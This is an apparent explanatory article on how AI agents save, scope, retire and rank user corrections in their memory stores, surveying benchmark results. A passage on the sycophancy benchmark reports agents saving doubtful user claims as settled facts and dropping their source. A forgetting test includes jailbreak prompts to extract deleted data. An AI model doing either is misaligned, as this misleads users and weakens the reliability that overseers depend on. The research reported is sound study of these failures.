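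Saving the note to the repository also makes it easier to verify. Copilot's repository memories cite the code that supports them, and the pnpm version record can confirm the note. A personal preference usually has no such file. Copilot automatically deletes entries that go unused for 28 days, according to GitHub's documentation, *Copilot Memory*, but successful use may reset the timer. An overly broad preference could therefore survive because the agent keeps applying it.

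Some corrections should apply to everyone. When Tablan and colleagues gave each of their two models the other's finished notes, both scored higher than they had without memory. Mistral Large rose from 6.4% to 28.9%, and Claude Sonnet 5 from 24.8% to 31.4%. The notes recorded how to apply one bank's policies, which are the same for every agent that works there. One customer's preferred email greeting would be a poor candidate for sharing.

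Agents often remember a preference but not where it applies. *Why Bother Me Again?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) simulated four users over four months, with 99 sessions each. The users had preferences about how the agent should behave, such as how much detail to give or whether to act without asking, and some of these differed between work and private life. An agent that kept its notes in a single file chose the right behavior 59.2% of the time, compared with 49.6% without memory. But where a user wanted different things in the two contexts, it got both right in only 14.4% of cases, compared with 21.8% without memory. In 26.9% of cases, it carried the preference from one context into the other. For example, one user asked in a private session to handle one task at a time, and the agent recorded this as a general rule and then followed it at work.

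There were only 18 such split preferences, so the drop below the level without memory could be due to chance. The models could follow the distinction when the experimenters supplied the correct setting for each context, choosing correctly in both contexts 99.5% of the time.

*BenchPreS* (2026) similarly found that models that applied stored preferences more readily did so whether or not the context was suitable. Telling models to apply preferences only where appropriate reduced the misuse but didn't end it. *PairPref* (2026) isolates the problem by changing only the situation and keeping the preference and the request the same, which is also a good way to test whether a saved correction has the right scope.

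### PersistBench: memories used where they don't belong

*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 500 cases, each with a new question and about ten stored memories. The memories were in the model's instructions, as in many chat products. In 200 cases, the question was about one part of the user's life, and the model failed if an irrelevant memory from another part inappropriately influenced its answer. In another 200, the question called for an objective answer, and the model failed if it deferred to a stored belief or trait of the user. The last 100 cases required the model to use a relevant memory, so that a model couldn't pass every case by ignoring its memories.

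| Model | Irrelevant memory affects answer | Answer defers to stored belief | Relevant memory missed or only partly used |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 (high) | 4.0% | 59.0% | 23.0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.0% | 88.0% | 53.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 17.5% | 82.0% | 55.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 18.0% | 87.5% | 2.0% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 33.5% | 94.0% | 30.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 38.0% | 98.5% | 14.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 40.0% | 83.5% | 11.0% |
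| GLM-4.7 | 47.0% | 99.0% | 21.0% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 49.5% | 97.0% | 10.0% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 56.5% | 99.5% | 6.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 59.0% | 96.0% | 59.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 59.5% | 96.5% | 20.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 59.5% | 100.0% | 4.0% |
| Kimi K2 0905 | 61.5% | 99.5% | 33.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 76.0% | 99.5% | 19.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79.5% | 99.0% | 4.0% |
| Grok 4 | 86.0% | 100.0% | 5.0% |
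| Qwen3-235B Thinking | 91.0% | 100.0% | 12.0% |

These rates are much higher than a user would see in daily use. Pulipaka and colleagues searched automatically for cases that made models fail, and in the first two groups a model failed a case if any of three replies failed. The median of 53% for irrelevant memories therefore means that between 22% and 53% of single replies failed. The figure is 22% if all cases are equally hard (1 − 0.78³ ≈ 0.53), and 53% if a model that fails a case fails it every time. The models are also about a year old, and the test involved no agent tasks.

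GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 rarely used irrelevant memories in their answers, but they failed to make full use of relevant ones in more than half of cases. Claude Opus 4.5 did well on both measures, which suggests that a model can leave out irrelevant memories and still use the relevant ones.

Filtering memories before they reached the model reduced one kind of failure but increased another. When Pulipaka and colleagues required a high similarity between memory and question, failures from irrelevant memories fell from 50% to 0%, but failures to use relevant ones rose from 20% to 97%. When a second model picked the memories, failures from irrelevant memories fell from 50% to 31%, and failures to use relevant ones rose from 19% to 27%. Because it is so hard to select the right memories at the time of use, a system should record a correction's scope when saving it, while the user's wording is still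 available.

### Do models know when to remember, verify or ask?

Li, Yao and Zheng (2026), in *Remember, Verify, or Ask?*, tested this choice directly. Each test item gives a model something a user said, a possible memory drawn from it, and a later situation in which the memory might apply. The model chooses among four actions:

- **Store it**, as with "I always prefer dark mode".
- **Use it only in its original context**, as with "Use APA for this report".
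- **Check an outside source**, as with a restaurant's opening hours a month later.
- **Ask the user**, as with "Make it like last time" when several earlier documents fit.

It is useful to distinguish checking files from asking the user because they resolve different doubts. An agent can learn from a file which package manager a repository uses, but only the user knows whether a preference extends to other projects.

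The main test had 70 items. The models saw either bare definitions of the four actions or the definitions with five rules for choosing.

| Model | Correct, definitions only | Correct, with rules | "Check" cases found, of 18 (without → with rules) | "Ask" cases found, of 12 (without → with rules) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 63% | 86% | 17 → 17 | 6 → 9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 81% | 84% | 16 → 18 | 6 → 8 |
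| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 63% | 12 → 17 | 0 → 1 |
| Gemma4-E4B | 63% | 73% | 13 → 16 | 5 → 3 |

All four models were better at recognizing when to check than when to ask. Because there were so few cases, the difference was statistically significant only in some conditions for the two small models, Qwen and Gemma. Without the rules, Qwen chose to store the memory in 7 of the 12 cases where it should have asked. A system that behaved this way would save its guess about an ambiguous correction without giving the user a chance to object.

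The models also chose differently when they had to call a tool instead of naming an action. Gemma called the tool for writing to memory 41 times in 70 items, 34 of them wrongly, and never asked the user. Sonnet's accuracy fell from 81% to 53%. The two prompts differed in other ways, so the tools may not be the cause. Even so, developers should test what a model actually writes to memory and not rely on its answers about what it would store.

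The scores may overstate the models' ability. Someone who knew only each item's hidden category, such as "stable preference", could score 80% by always giving the most common answer for that category. The models also saw the later situation before choosing, whereas an agent that has just been corrected has to guess where the correction will matter.

A smaller set of 36 items, based on real chat messages, better reflects what users actually say. The annotators judged that 21 of these remarks applied only in their original context and that 7 should be stored. The two initial annotators agreed about the action on only 74% of the items they both found usable. Some of these choices may not have a single right answer.

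### Storing at once or confirming first

The argument for storing a correction at once is that users shouldn't have to repeat themselves. In the coding sessions that Tang and colleagues studied, the next session in the same repository had a visible problem 51.9% of the time after a session with one, compared with 33.6% after a session without one. Forgotten corrections explain at most part of this difference, because some repositories are harder to work on. But each kind of problem also tended to be followed by the same kind, as one would expect if agents weren't learning from users' objections.

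Careful selection can also make results worse. *Personalize-then-Store* (2026) tested three methods for deciding, session by session, what to store for a given user. Perfect decisions would have kept considerably more of the useful information, but two of the methods did worse than a uniform policy and the third did only slightly better. Asking users to confirm everything is also a burden, since many want an agent to stop repeating questions and seeking unnecessary confirmation.

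But users can also be joking, speaking of one case, or wrong, and a false claim, once saved, may mislead every session that loads it. Users also notice a correction that wasn't saved more easily than one that was saved too broadly. If an agent fails to save the pnpm correction, it runs npm again in the same repository, where the user already knows to look. If it saves the correction too broadly, the damage appears in another project, perhaps weeks later, and the user may not connect it with the earlier remark.

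Whether an agent should store a correction, not store it or ask the user depends on the probability *q* that the correction is meant to last and on how bad each error is. Not storing it has an expected loss of *q* times the loss from a repeated correction, and storing it has an expected loss of (1 − *q*) times the loss from a wrong save. Suppose the loss is 1 for a repeated correction, 5 for a wrong save and 0.3 for a question. The agent should then store the correction if *q* is above 0.94, not store it if *q* is below 0.30, and ask in between. If the loss from a wrong save is only 1, the agent should store the correction if *q* is above 0.70. The rules of Li, Yao and Zheng favor the more cautious action in doubtful cases, but they didn't measure these losses, which probably vary a lot between a chat assistant and an agent that can deploy code.

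Waiting for a repetition is an easy alternative to asking. Anthropic advises Claude Code users to write a rule down when the agent makes the same mistake a second time or when they type the same correction again. Waiting lets the agent make the mistake once more, which is acceptable if the mistake is a formatting habit but not if it is deleting a database. An agent can also hold a rule back, as TellOnce does when it can't determine a correction's meaning or scope.

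### A short decision procedure

1. Fix the current output, and store nothing if the remark is a joke or concerns only that output.
2. If the user said only that something is wrong and the mistake could recur, ask what would be right. Without an answer, record at most what to avoid.
3. If a file or another source can settle the matter, check it. For pnpm, look for the version record in the repository.
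4. If the user asked the agent to remember the correction or clearly stated a standing rule, store it at once. Use the narrowest scope that fits the user's words, and keep those words with the note. "We're on pnpm here" belongs to this repository.
5. If the duration or scope is still unclear, ask one specific question when a wrong guess would be costly, such as "Only in this repository, or in all your projects?" Otherwise, follow the correction for the session and store it if the user has to repeat it.
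6. Tell the user what the agent saved and where it will apply, and widen the scope only when the same correction comes up elsewhere.

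## Retiring memories that a correction has made wrong

An agent that has stored the correction "this repository uses pnpm" with the right scope may still have the March note, "install dependencies with npm", and an April project summary that also mentions npm. Both need to be retired, which can be done in several ways.

### Five ways to handle the old note

| Option | What happens to the old text | Cost | Information lost | Can someone undo it? |
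|---|---|---|---|---|
| Append | The March note stays, and the new note joins it | Almost nothing at first, but later searches may return both | None | Yes, by deleting the new note |
| Overwrite | The March note now reads "install dependencies with pnpm" | Finding the old note, often with an extra model call | The old value and the date of the change | Only from a backup or version history |
| Mark as outdated | The March note stays, with the dates between which it applied | Extra fields, and a search that respects them | None | Yes, by removing the mark |
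| Delete | The March note disappears | Finding every copy | The old value and the evidence that it changed | Only from a backup |
| Rebuild the summary | The system writes the April summary again from records that still hold | A model call per summary, and a list of each summary's sources | Any detail the new version omits | Partly, if the source records still exist |

A system can combine these methods, for example by marking the note and rebuilding the summary. For most corrections, marking is the safest choice because users are sometimes wrong and teams sometimes return to their old practice. Deletion makes more sense for a leaked password or a medical detail, where keeping the old text is the problem.

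### Why an outdated note can be worse than no memory

Adding new notes without retiring old ones is the easiest option to build, and it works until something changes. In *TEPA*, Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) simulated an agent that picks a tool for each task and remembers which tools worked. Each of 50 runs had 160 tasks in four phases of 40. In the reversal phase, tools that had been right became wrong, and the agent had to learn this from its failures. An agent that kept every note active succeeded on 21.0% of the tasks in that phase, compared with 30.9% for an agent with no memory.

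The agent without memory chose a tool afresh each time and was sometimes right. Old notes led the agent with memory toward tools that no longer worked. Searching the notes does not prevent this, because a note on the right topic still matches the query after it has become false.

Zhou and colleagues put this as a simple inequality. Let ξ be the probability that a search returns the outdated note, and η the probability that the agent then follows it. Compared with a store that has retired the note, keeping it adds at least ξη to the error rate. If b is the benefit of the notes that are still correct, memory does more harm than good when

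ξη > b.

If the search returns the old note 80% of the time and the agent follows it in half of those cases, the other notes have to prevent errors 40% of the time for the agent to break even.

Simple overwriting, which kept only the latest success for each kind of task, also scored 21.0%. An old record stayed until a new success replaced it, and an agent that keeps following the old record rarely succeeds.

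TEPA, the system that Zhou and colleagues propose, scored 95.0%, or about two failures in 40 tasks. Most of the failures came just after the reversal. TEPA files each note under a key that identifies its subject, and counts the observations that support the note (s) and contradict it (f). It estimates the note's validity as (s + 1)/(s + f + 2) and retires the note when this falls below 0.3 after at least five observations. By that rule alone, a note that had been right ten times would survive 24 contradictions, so a second rule uses only recent outcomes and can retire the note much sooner. TEPA moves retired notes to an archive that it excludes from searches, and can reactivate them if the old value becomes right again.

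A fixed program, not a language model, chose the tools in this test, so the result shows how a memory rule affects an agent that acts on its notes without checking them. A capable model that saw both notes might notice the conflict. A user who corrects the agent also states the change outright, so the agent shouldn't need several failures before accepting it.

Another experiment, closer to that situation, used a benchmark in which the text states each new fact directly and a language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, answers questions. Keeping only the latest value for each fact scored 89.0%, the same as TEPA, while keeping everything scored 58.3%. For explicit corrections, plain replacement may therefore be enough, provided the system recognizes that two statements concern the same fact. That condition matters, because in the tool simulation TEPA's success in the reversal phase fell from 95.0% to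 77.7% when the experimenters corrupted the keys 20% of the time.

TEPA's advantage also disappeared on harder versions of the benchmark. When answers required combining several facts, TEPA scored 4% and the append-only store 8%. On the longest version, TEPA scored 0% and the append-only store 35%. Zhou and colleagues attribute these failures to retrieval.

Retiring outdated memories can also prevent harm without making an agent better than one with no memory. In a simulation of changing user preferences, the append-only agent succeeded 13.8% of the time after a preference reversed, compared with 83.7% for an agent without memory. A version of TEPA that tries out new notes before activating them reached 87.2%. Over the whole simulation, though, this version did no better than the agent without memory (a difference of 0.2 percentage points, 95% interval −1.1 to 1.4).

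### What goes wrong with overwriting, marking and deleting

Overwriting an outdated memory gets the current answer right but loses the earlier one. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, tested a system in which a language model rewrites old memories in place. It answered all 100 questions about the current state correctly but failed 58 of 100 questions about the past. When one user changed profession from accountant to data scientist, the system replaced "accountant" in the original note and could no longer say what the user did before. A coding agent may also need such history, for example to explain why an old release contains an npm version record.

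An overwrite can also fail even though the memory store's labels indicate that it worked. When *StaleBench* ran one version of the memory product Mem0 with a small model, an update could relabel a note as current but leave the old text in place. A larger model did rewrite the text.

Putting the whole history in one note ("used npm, then switched to pnpm") can make the model that reads it less accurate. One system in *StaleBench* wrote notes like this when it ran on the larger model. A reading model answered 61.3% of questions correctly from those notes, compared with 83.3% from the notes the smaller model wrote.

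Marking avoids these losses, but only if the search uses the marks. Graphiti, an open-source memory system that stores facts as a graph, marked the old fact as invalid in 157 of the 179 changes in *StaleBench*. But its default search ignored the marks, and the current value came first in only 34.7% of searches, worse than when everything was stored without marks. When the testers made the search use the marks, the current value came first in 83.3% of searches, and the reading model's accuracy rose from 59.3% to 89.3%.

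The main advantage of marking a memory as retired is that a mistake is easy to reverse. *MEMOIR* (2026) retires an older item when a newer one seems to contradict it, but keeps the text in case a later question shows that both were true under different conditions. For example, a repository might use pnpm for the main application and npm for one old subproject. *MEMOIR* has tested restoring retired items only on a small scale, so how often this happens in practice is unknown.

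Agents are bad at deleting memories on request. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Forget When Asked?*, wrote 135 requests to forget something into long simulated conversations. Some named a single fact, some a whole category or period, and some asked the agent to replace a fact with a new value. Each conversation had a matching version without the requests, so that a system couldn't get credit for forgetting something it had never stored. Across six memory systems and three underlying models, no combination fully carried out more than two of the 135 requests (1.5%). The systems either left information that simple questioning could extract or deleted far more than the user had asked.

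This standard is stricter than most corrections require, because a system also had to withstand role-play and "jailbreak" prompts designed to extract the old information. A user who has switched to pnpm doesn't care whether someone can trick the agent into mentioning npm. But the excessive deletions matter for any correction, because they can remove other instructions the user still relies on.

### When the agent rewrites its own summary

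Some agents keep one running summary instead of separate notes that can be marked or deleted. They rewrite the summary after each session, and each rewrite has to keep what is still true and drop what isn't.

In *Supersede*, Patel (2026) tested models on 78 questions about facts that had changed during a conversation. GPT-5.4 answered 92% correctly with the full history in context. It answered 77% correctly when it could keep only 300 characters of notes, which it rewrote after each session without seeing earlier sessions again. With only the notes, it missed 13 questions it had answered correctly with the full history, and correctly answered one it had missed. The older GPT-4.1 fell further, from 91% to 64%.

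The notes were often missing the fact entirely. When asked where someone named Rachel had moved, GPT-5.4 answered that it had no information about her. This is a different failure from repeating her old address, and retiring outdated notes more carefully wouldn't fix it. Patel tested only facts that had changed, so the 15-point gap may partly reflect how much information 300-character summaries lose, whether or not a fact has changed.

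Accuracy fell further in longer conversations. On 25 of the questions, GPT-4.1-mini scored 68% when the history was about two sessions long and 28% when it was about 48 sessions long. Patel then let the notes grow in proportion, to about 7,150 characters, and the score stayed at 28%. Every answer changed, but four improved and four got worse. With only 25 questions, the test could easily have missed a moderate benefit. The added sessions were also unrelated conversation, so the test shows the effect of having more to summarize but provides little evidence about facts that change more often.

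#### Would a longer context solve the problem?

An agent that could reread its whole history wouldn't need a summary. The 92% result supports this for short histories. Patel also found that leading models with the whole conversation in context scored 100% on artificial conversations containing explicit updates, such as "I moved again; I'm in Atlanta now". An agent that can reread a short history is therefore unlikely to mishandle an explicit correction in it.

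But the histories behind the 92% averaged only about two sessions. Patel didn't test the full-history condition on the 48-session version, although its roughly 122,000 tokens would fit in many current context windows. So *Supersede* doesn't show whether a longer context would have corrected those answers. The failure of the larger notes doesn't show this either, because at 7,150 characters they were still a summary. In MemOps, GPT-4o became less accurate with the longer history, which suggests that length can reduce accuracy even when the full history is in context.

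When a model rereads the full history, it also rereads every outdated statement and has to work out each time which statements are current. Retiring an old note once would avoid that repeated work. A longer context is a good reason to summarize later and less often, but an agent that someone uses for a year will still need some way to retire outdated memories.

#### Training a model to keep its notes current

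Patel also turned the test into a training environment. The model reads six to eight artificial sessions, rewriting its notes after each one, and earns a reward if its final answer gives the current value. The environment can also penalize outdated answers, but the reported run didn't do this. Patel trained an adapter for Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on 2,000 such conversations using GRPO, a method that has the model attempt each task several times and reinforces the higher-scoring attempts.

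The average reward on the artificial conversations rose from 0.66 to 0.97. Training then stopped because nearly every attempt succeeded, which left no differences between attempts to learn from. On the 78 real questions, the number of correct answers rose from 7 (9.0%) to 13 (16.7%), but the trained model still got five out of six wrong. The improvement suggests that the skill can transfer from artificial to real conversations, though a gain of six questions in a single run could be partly luck.

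Rewriting memories can also damage good information. Zhang's *Useful memories become faulty* describes an experiment in which GPT-5.4 repeatedly condensed correct solutions to ARC-AGI problems, a set of abstract pattern puzzles, into written lessons. Using those lessons, it failed 54% of the puzzles it had previously solved without memory. An agent that only kept or deleted whole records of past attempts did at least as well as every system that rewrote them. When a correction makes a summary wrong, rebuilding it from the original records is therefore safer than editing the last version again.

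### Copies and conclusions that outlive the original

Retiring a wrong memory doesn't change later summaries, which can still repeat it. In *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents*, a paper from the software company Workday, Chen, Zhang and colleagues measured how often such copies survive. They planted random codes such as "XQ7-VIOLET-3829" in 50 chat histories and had a memory system summarize each session. They then deleted the codes in several ways and tried to get the agent to reveal them.

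| Action, with summaries that list key facts | Codes still recoverable, Gemma 3 12B | Codes still recoverable, GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No deletion | 21% | 20% |
| Delete from the original messages only | 21% | 22% |
| Also rebuild the summary, purge the code from it, or replace the code with "[REDACTED]" | 0% | 0% |

Deleting the original made no measurable difference once summaries existed. The recovery rate was only about 20% because most summaries had left out the random code. Ordinary facts are likely to survive more often, since Chen and colleagues found that summaries preserved facts that can be paraphrased much more reliably than they preserved exact strings. All three ways of treating the summary worked equally well, with no recoveries in 50 histories, though the true rate could still be as high as about 6%.

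*AfterDeleteBench* (Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues, 2026) added a control to this kind of test. It compared an agent that had received a secret code and then deleted the source message with an identical agent that had never received the code. One direct question recovered the code from the first agent in about two thirds of cases and never from the second. Even with every full copy removed, three models reconstructed the code in 62–99% of cases when its parts remained in separate notes, along with the rule for combining them.

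Saleh and colleagues recorded which messages each summary drew on, then removed or rebuilt every summary that had used a deleted message. This reduced recovery of the deleted message to zero, but it required a complete list of each summary's sources, which a deployed system may not have.

Such a list also has to reflect later changes to the sources. *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (2026) describes a memory that correctly cites a record from day 31. On day 68, a newer record withdraws the rule in the old one. The citation is still accurate and the memory's text hasn't changed, so an agent making a decision on day 79 will act on the withdrawn rule unless it checks for a newer record.

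#### Following the links: PACMI

PACMI, the system that Wang and colleagues built, records which memories depend on which others and follows those links when something changes. In their example, an agent has noted that a hotel has rooms, concluded that the hotel suits a trip, and decided to book it. Then it learns that the hotel is sold out. PACMI proceeds as follows:

1. A language model compares the new information with existing memories and identifies the ones it directly replaces. The note about available rooms becomes "superseded".
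2. PACMI follows the links from that note. The conclusion it supported becomes "needs verification", since it might still hold for other reasons.
3. The decision that used this conclusion becomes "historical only".
4. Memories without such a link stay active, even if they are about the same hotel.
5. When a question arrives, the search favors active memories, or older ones if the question is about the past. A separate check looks for questions that assume an outdated fact.

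Every memory keeps its original text. For the pnpm correction, PACMI could flag the release checklist full of npm commands if the checklist were linked to the March note.

Wang and colleagues tested this on 100 cases, each with one question about the current state, one that wrongly assumed the old state still held, and one about the past.

| Method | Current state | Outdated assumption | Past state | Overall |
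|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity search | 95% | 28% | 100% | 74% |
| Similarity and recency | 100% | 39% | 95% | 78% |
| Rewriting old memories | 100% | 47% | 42% | 63% |
| Marking only the direct conflict | 97% | 43% | 100% | 80% |
| Linking related notes | 100% | 71% | 100% | 90% |
| PACMI | 100% | 97% | 100% | 99% |

Most of PACMI's lead comes from the check for outdated assumptions. Without it, errors on those questions rose from 3 to 50 out of 100. Turning off the step that follows links raised errors from 3 to 11 out of 300, a difference that chance could explain (p = 0.057). A small effect is unsurprising because each case had only six old memories and the search returned five items, so the model nearly always saw the new information without this step. *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?* also reports a modest gain from removing an outdated conclusion. Following links may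 matter more in a large memory store, but neither experiment tested one.

The experimenters gave PACMI the correct links. A real system would have to work them out from its notes, and wrong links could retire good memories. The test couldn't detect this problem, because every memory linked to the changed fact was affected. The check also requires an extra model call for each question, so PACMI made 400 additional calls, while the best of the other methods made 100.

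Some traces of an outdated memory have no link to it. *MemCut* (2026) tests secrets that an agent could also infer from the user's other messages. After a model deleted the message that disclosed the secret and ten others, a reader could still recover the secret from the remaining messages in 39–76% of cases. Similarly, after a correction, an agent might still infer from old command logs that a project uses npm. This is less serious for an ordinary correction than for a secret, because the store also contains the new value, which contradicts the inference.

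### When the user's claim is the mistake

Sometimes the correction itself is wrong and should be removed. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* studies such cases using the Personal Agent Sycophancy Benchmark (PASB). Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with users whether or not they are right. In each of 1,600 tasks, a user makes a doubtful claim during a five-turn chat. The experimenters then wipe the conversation but keep the agent's notes, and ask three neutral questions in a new session.

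In one task, the user insists that throwing things away is never right and calls the alternative "Sentimental Archiving". The agent saves this as a preference. When someone later asks for a guide to help clients clear a cluttered room, the agent tells the clients to catalog every item under Sentimental Archiving.

Across 16 models and two agent frameworks, Hermes-Agent and OpenClaw, later answers relied on the claim 68.1% of the time when the agent had saved it and 35.6% when it had not. The second figure isn't zero because a model can favor the same answer without a saved note. Part of the gap could arise because agents save the most convincing claims. But the gap was still 28.4 percentage points within the same task and 25.3 within the same pairing of model and framework.

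In 38.8% of runs, agents gave the user's claim more authority than the user had, recording it as a settled preference, fact or procedure. In 25.0%, the note no longer showed that the claim came from the user. Hermes-Agent saved 74% of claims that users presented as a signed note, but only 23% of the same claims when they sounded like passing opinions, so a mistake is more likely to be kept if the user words it confidently.

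Newer models fail much less often. With Hermes-Agent, the failure rate fell from 70.8% for GPT-5.5 to 15.2% for GPT-6 Sol. The latest generation of the four model families compared still failed much more often when the claim had been saved (40.8%) than when it had not (16.8%).

#### Warning the agent before it writes

The experimenters tried several remedies on one model, MiniMax-M3. With Hermes-Agent, a mild warning before the chat only slightly reduced the share of runs in which the agent saved the claim, from 22.8% to 20.8%, and the failure rate, from 35.3% to 33.6%. A strong instruction not to save the claim reduced saves to 14.2% and failures to 29.3%. That failure rate was about the same as in runs where the agent had saved nothing (30.0%). With OpenClaw, failures fell from 36.5% to 34.3% after the warning and to 29.9% after the instruction.

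This remedy is harder to use outside an experiment. The experimenters knew which claim was doubtful, but a deployed agent usually lacks that information, and a general instruction to save less would also stop it from saving good corrections.

#### Taking the claim back

Once the claim was in the notes, the experimenters compared three remedies, each over two turns of conversation. These are the failure rates when the later questions stayed in the same subject area:

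| Remedy | Hermes-Agent | OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.3% | 37.9% |
| The user takes the claim back in conversation | 33.6% | 35.1% |
| The user asks the agent to correct or delete the note | 30.3% | 31.6% |
| The agent treats every note as unverified | 27.8% | 29.4% |

Retracting the claim produced a little under half the improvement that asking the agent to change the note did. A retraction can affect the next session only if the agent also updates its notes, which the user hasn't asked it to do. These differences look small partly because the rates cover every run, and MiniMax-M3 had saved the claim in fewer than a quarter of them.

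Asking for an edit helped even though most of the saved claims stayed in the notes. The agents may have added a qualification next to the claim instead of removing it, but the published results don't show whether they did.

Treating every note as unverified gave the lowest failure rate in the table, and it doesn't require anyone to find the bad note. But it also applies to accurate notes, so the agent may stop following useful preferences and valid corrections that users wanted to keep. PASB doesn't measure how often this happens. For a known mistake, a specific request is better: "Delete the note that says we use npm, and show me what the file says now."

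## Ranking the corrected memory above the old one

Suppose nobody has retired the March note, "install dependencies with npm", and the store now also contains the correction to use pnpm. When the agent next looks up which package manager to use, an ordinary search ranks the two notes almost at random. The usual remedies rank the correction first, but the old note stays in the results the model reads.

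### Why both notes match the question

The old note and the corrected one both match the question "Which package manager does this repository use?" because both are about this repository's package manager. They differ in the answer, npm or pnpm, which the question doesn't contain. With either embedding or keyword search, their ranking therefore depends on incidental differences in wording.

S M Mahbub Murshed built *StaleBench* to measure this failure on 892 facts that changed between 2010 and 2020, such as which team the cyclist Peter Sagan rode for. The facts and their dates come from Wikidata. Murshed wrote each version of a fact into a store as a sentence, in chronological order, and then queried the store for the current value. On the 468 facts he set aside for reporting results, plain embedding search ranked an outdated version first in 53.0% of queries and the current one first in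 46.4%, about what a coin toss would give. Keyword search ranked an outdated version first in 59.2%.

### Two ways to favor newer notes

Timestamp reranking takes the k most similar items and moves the newest of them to the top. Recency weighting adds a bonus to every item's score that shrinks as the item ages:

score = similarity + λ · d^age

Here λ is the bonus for a brand-new item, and d, a number between 0 and 1, determines how fast the bonus fades.

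Suppose the npm note has a similarity of 0.82 to the question, and the pnpm correction, written 95 days later, has 0.80. Plain search returns the npm note first. Timestamp reranking with k = 2 puts the correction first. So does recency weighting with λ = 0.1 and d = 0.99 per day, but only for a while:

| | Score 5 days after the correction | Score 365 days after the correction |
|---|---|---|
| npm note | 0.82 + 0.037 = 0.857 | 0.82 + 0.001 = 0.821 |
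| pnpm correction | 0.80 + 0.095 = 0.895 | 0.80 + 0.003 = 0.803 |

Both bonuses fade toward zero, so similarity determines the order again. With these numbers, the npm note returns to first place about 112 days after the correction. The user would see the agent repeat its old mistake even though nobody had changed the memory store. A larger λ postpones this, but it also helps recent notes on other subjects outrank relevant ones.

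*FadeMem* (2026) avoids that particular problem by comparing the two notes with each other. Once a language model has judged them contradictory, the system multiplies the older note's strength by

exp(−ρ · min(age gap / W, 1)),

where ρ sets how strong the suppression can get and W is a number of days. With ρ = 1 and W = 30, a note 95 days older than the correction keeps 37% of its strength. A note that the agent wrote yesterday keeps 97%, which seems backwards for corrections, since users often correct a mistake soon after the agent makes it.

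Timestamp reranking depends on k. If k is too small, the current version may not be among the candidates, and if it is too large, a recent note about something else can rank first. Murshed found that k = 2 worked best on the facts used for tuning. With that setting, the current version ranked first for 96.7% of the 423 test facts with exactly two versions, but for only 53.3% of the 45 with three or more, because two outdated versions can fill both candidate places. A team that had switched package managers from npm to Yarn and then to pnpm would have this problem.

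### The right note first, and the wrong one still there

Over all 468 facts, timestamp reranking raised the share of queries that returned the current version first from 46.4% to 92.5%. Recency weighting raised it to 78.4%. However, a model usually reads several results, and reranking removes none of them. The top five results included both a current and an outdated version in 97.4% of queries, the same share as before reranking. *StaleBench* calls this share contamination@5. A search that returned five outdated versions would not count as contaminated, so the figure is useful only alongside the share of queries that return the current version.

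Murshed then had two models answer the questions from the top five results:

| What the system stores and how it ranks | Current version first | Contamination@5 | Qwen2.5 14B correct | GLM-4.6 correct | Qwen2.5 14B correct, dates shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything, by similarity | 46.4% | 97.4% | 55.8% | 61.1% | 95.9% |
| Everything, reranked by timestamp | 92.5% | 97.4% | 32.9% | 67.7% | 95.7% |
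| Everything, name matched to the question, newest first | 98.9% | 99.8% | 32.7% | 68.4% | 98.3% |
| Latest version only, name matched to the question | 98.9% | 0% | 98.3% | 97.9% | 98.3% |

Reranking made Qwen2.5 considerably worse, even though it put the right answer at the top of the page.

The last two rows are the most informative comparison. Both systems identify the subject of the question and look it up directly, and they return the same first result for all 468 queries, so an evaluation of the first result alone would rate them equally. They differ only in whether older versions fill the places below the first result. That difference lowered Qwen2.5's score by 65.6 percentage points and GLM-4.6's by 29.5.

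The order of the results also mattered. With Qwen2.5, reranking scored 22.9 points worse than plain search, but 13.9 points better when Murshed reversed the five results. The model probably gave more weight to whichever version came last. If other models do the same, that would be a reason to put the newest note at the end.

Showing the model the year stored with each statement was the easiest improvement in the experiment, and it nearly eliminated the problem. Qwen2.5 then did as well without reranking as with it. The store was small enough that the top five memories nearly always included the current version, so ranking may still help in larger ones.

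Reranking only works if the dates are right. When Murshed shuffled the timestamps, it put the current version first in only 48.4% of queries. Overwriting old versions doesn't rely on timestamps, but it depends on facts arriving in order. Shuffling their arrival order reduced one overwriting system's score from 97.2% to 47.2%. In a real store, a summary written today that repeats the old npm instruction may get today's date, and would then rank above last week's correction under either formula.

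### Recognizing two notes about the same fact

To overwrite an old version, a system has to recognize that the new statement concerns the same fact. That is easy when every statement contains the full name "Marcelo Ebrard". In ordinary text, later mentions are more likely to say "Ebrard". Murshed reran the test with short names in the later statements wherever a subject had one, while the questions kept the full name. These are the shares of queries with the current version first:

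| Method | Full names | Short names |
|---|---|---|
| Timestamp reranking, no overwriting | 92.5% | 73.7% |
| Overwrite if the embeddings are similar enough | 85.9% | 51.3% |
| Overwrite if the name matches exactly | 97.2% | 16.9% |
| Overwrite if the name matches approximately | 96.8% | 71.4% |
| The same, and match the question's name too | 98.9% | 83.1% |
| The same, with a list of known short names | 99.4% | 91.2% |

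Exact matching fails because the system treats "Ebrard" as a different subject from "Marcelo Ebrard" and keeps both versions. Approximate matching compares three-letter sequences, so it can link the two names. Applying the same matching to the question adds almost 12 points without extra data or model calls. Without it, the system may have kept the right note under "Ebrard" but missed it in a similarity search for "Marcelo Ebrard". According to Murshed, deployed memory systems generally match names only when writing to memory.

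These results are optimistic because the list of names contained only the 468 subjects that the questions asked about. With 2,995 names on the list, overwriting by approximate match trailed a system that always recognized when two statements were about the same fact by 28.6 points, up from 11.3. The test also excludes pronouns and explicit retractions, both of which are common in corrections. A correction like "We're on pnpm here" doesn't name the repository. The system can identify the open repository when it saves the correction, so it should add the name then.

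### Mem0, Graphiti and LangMem

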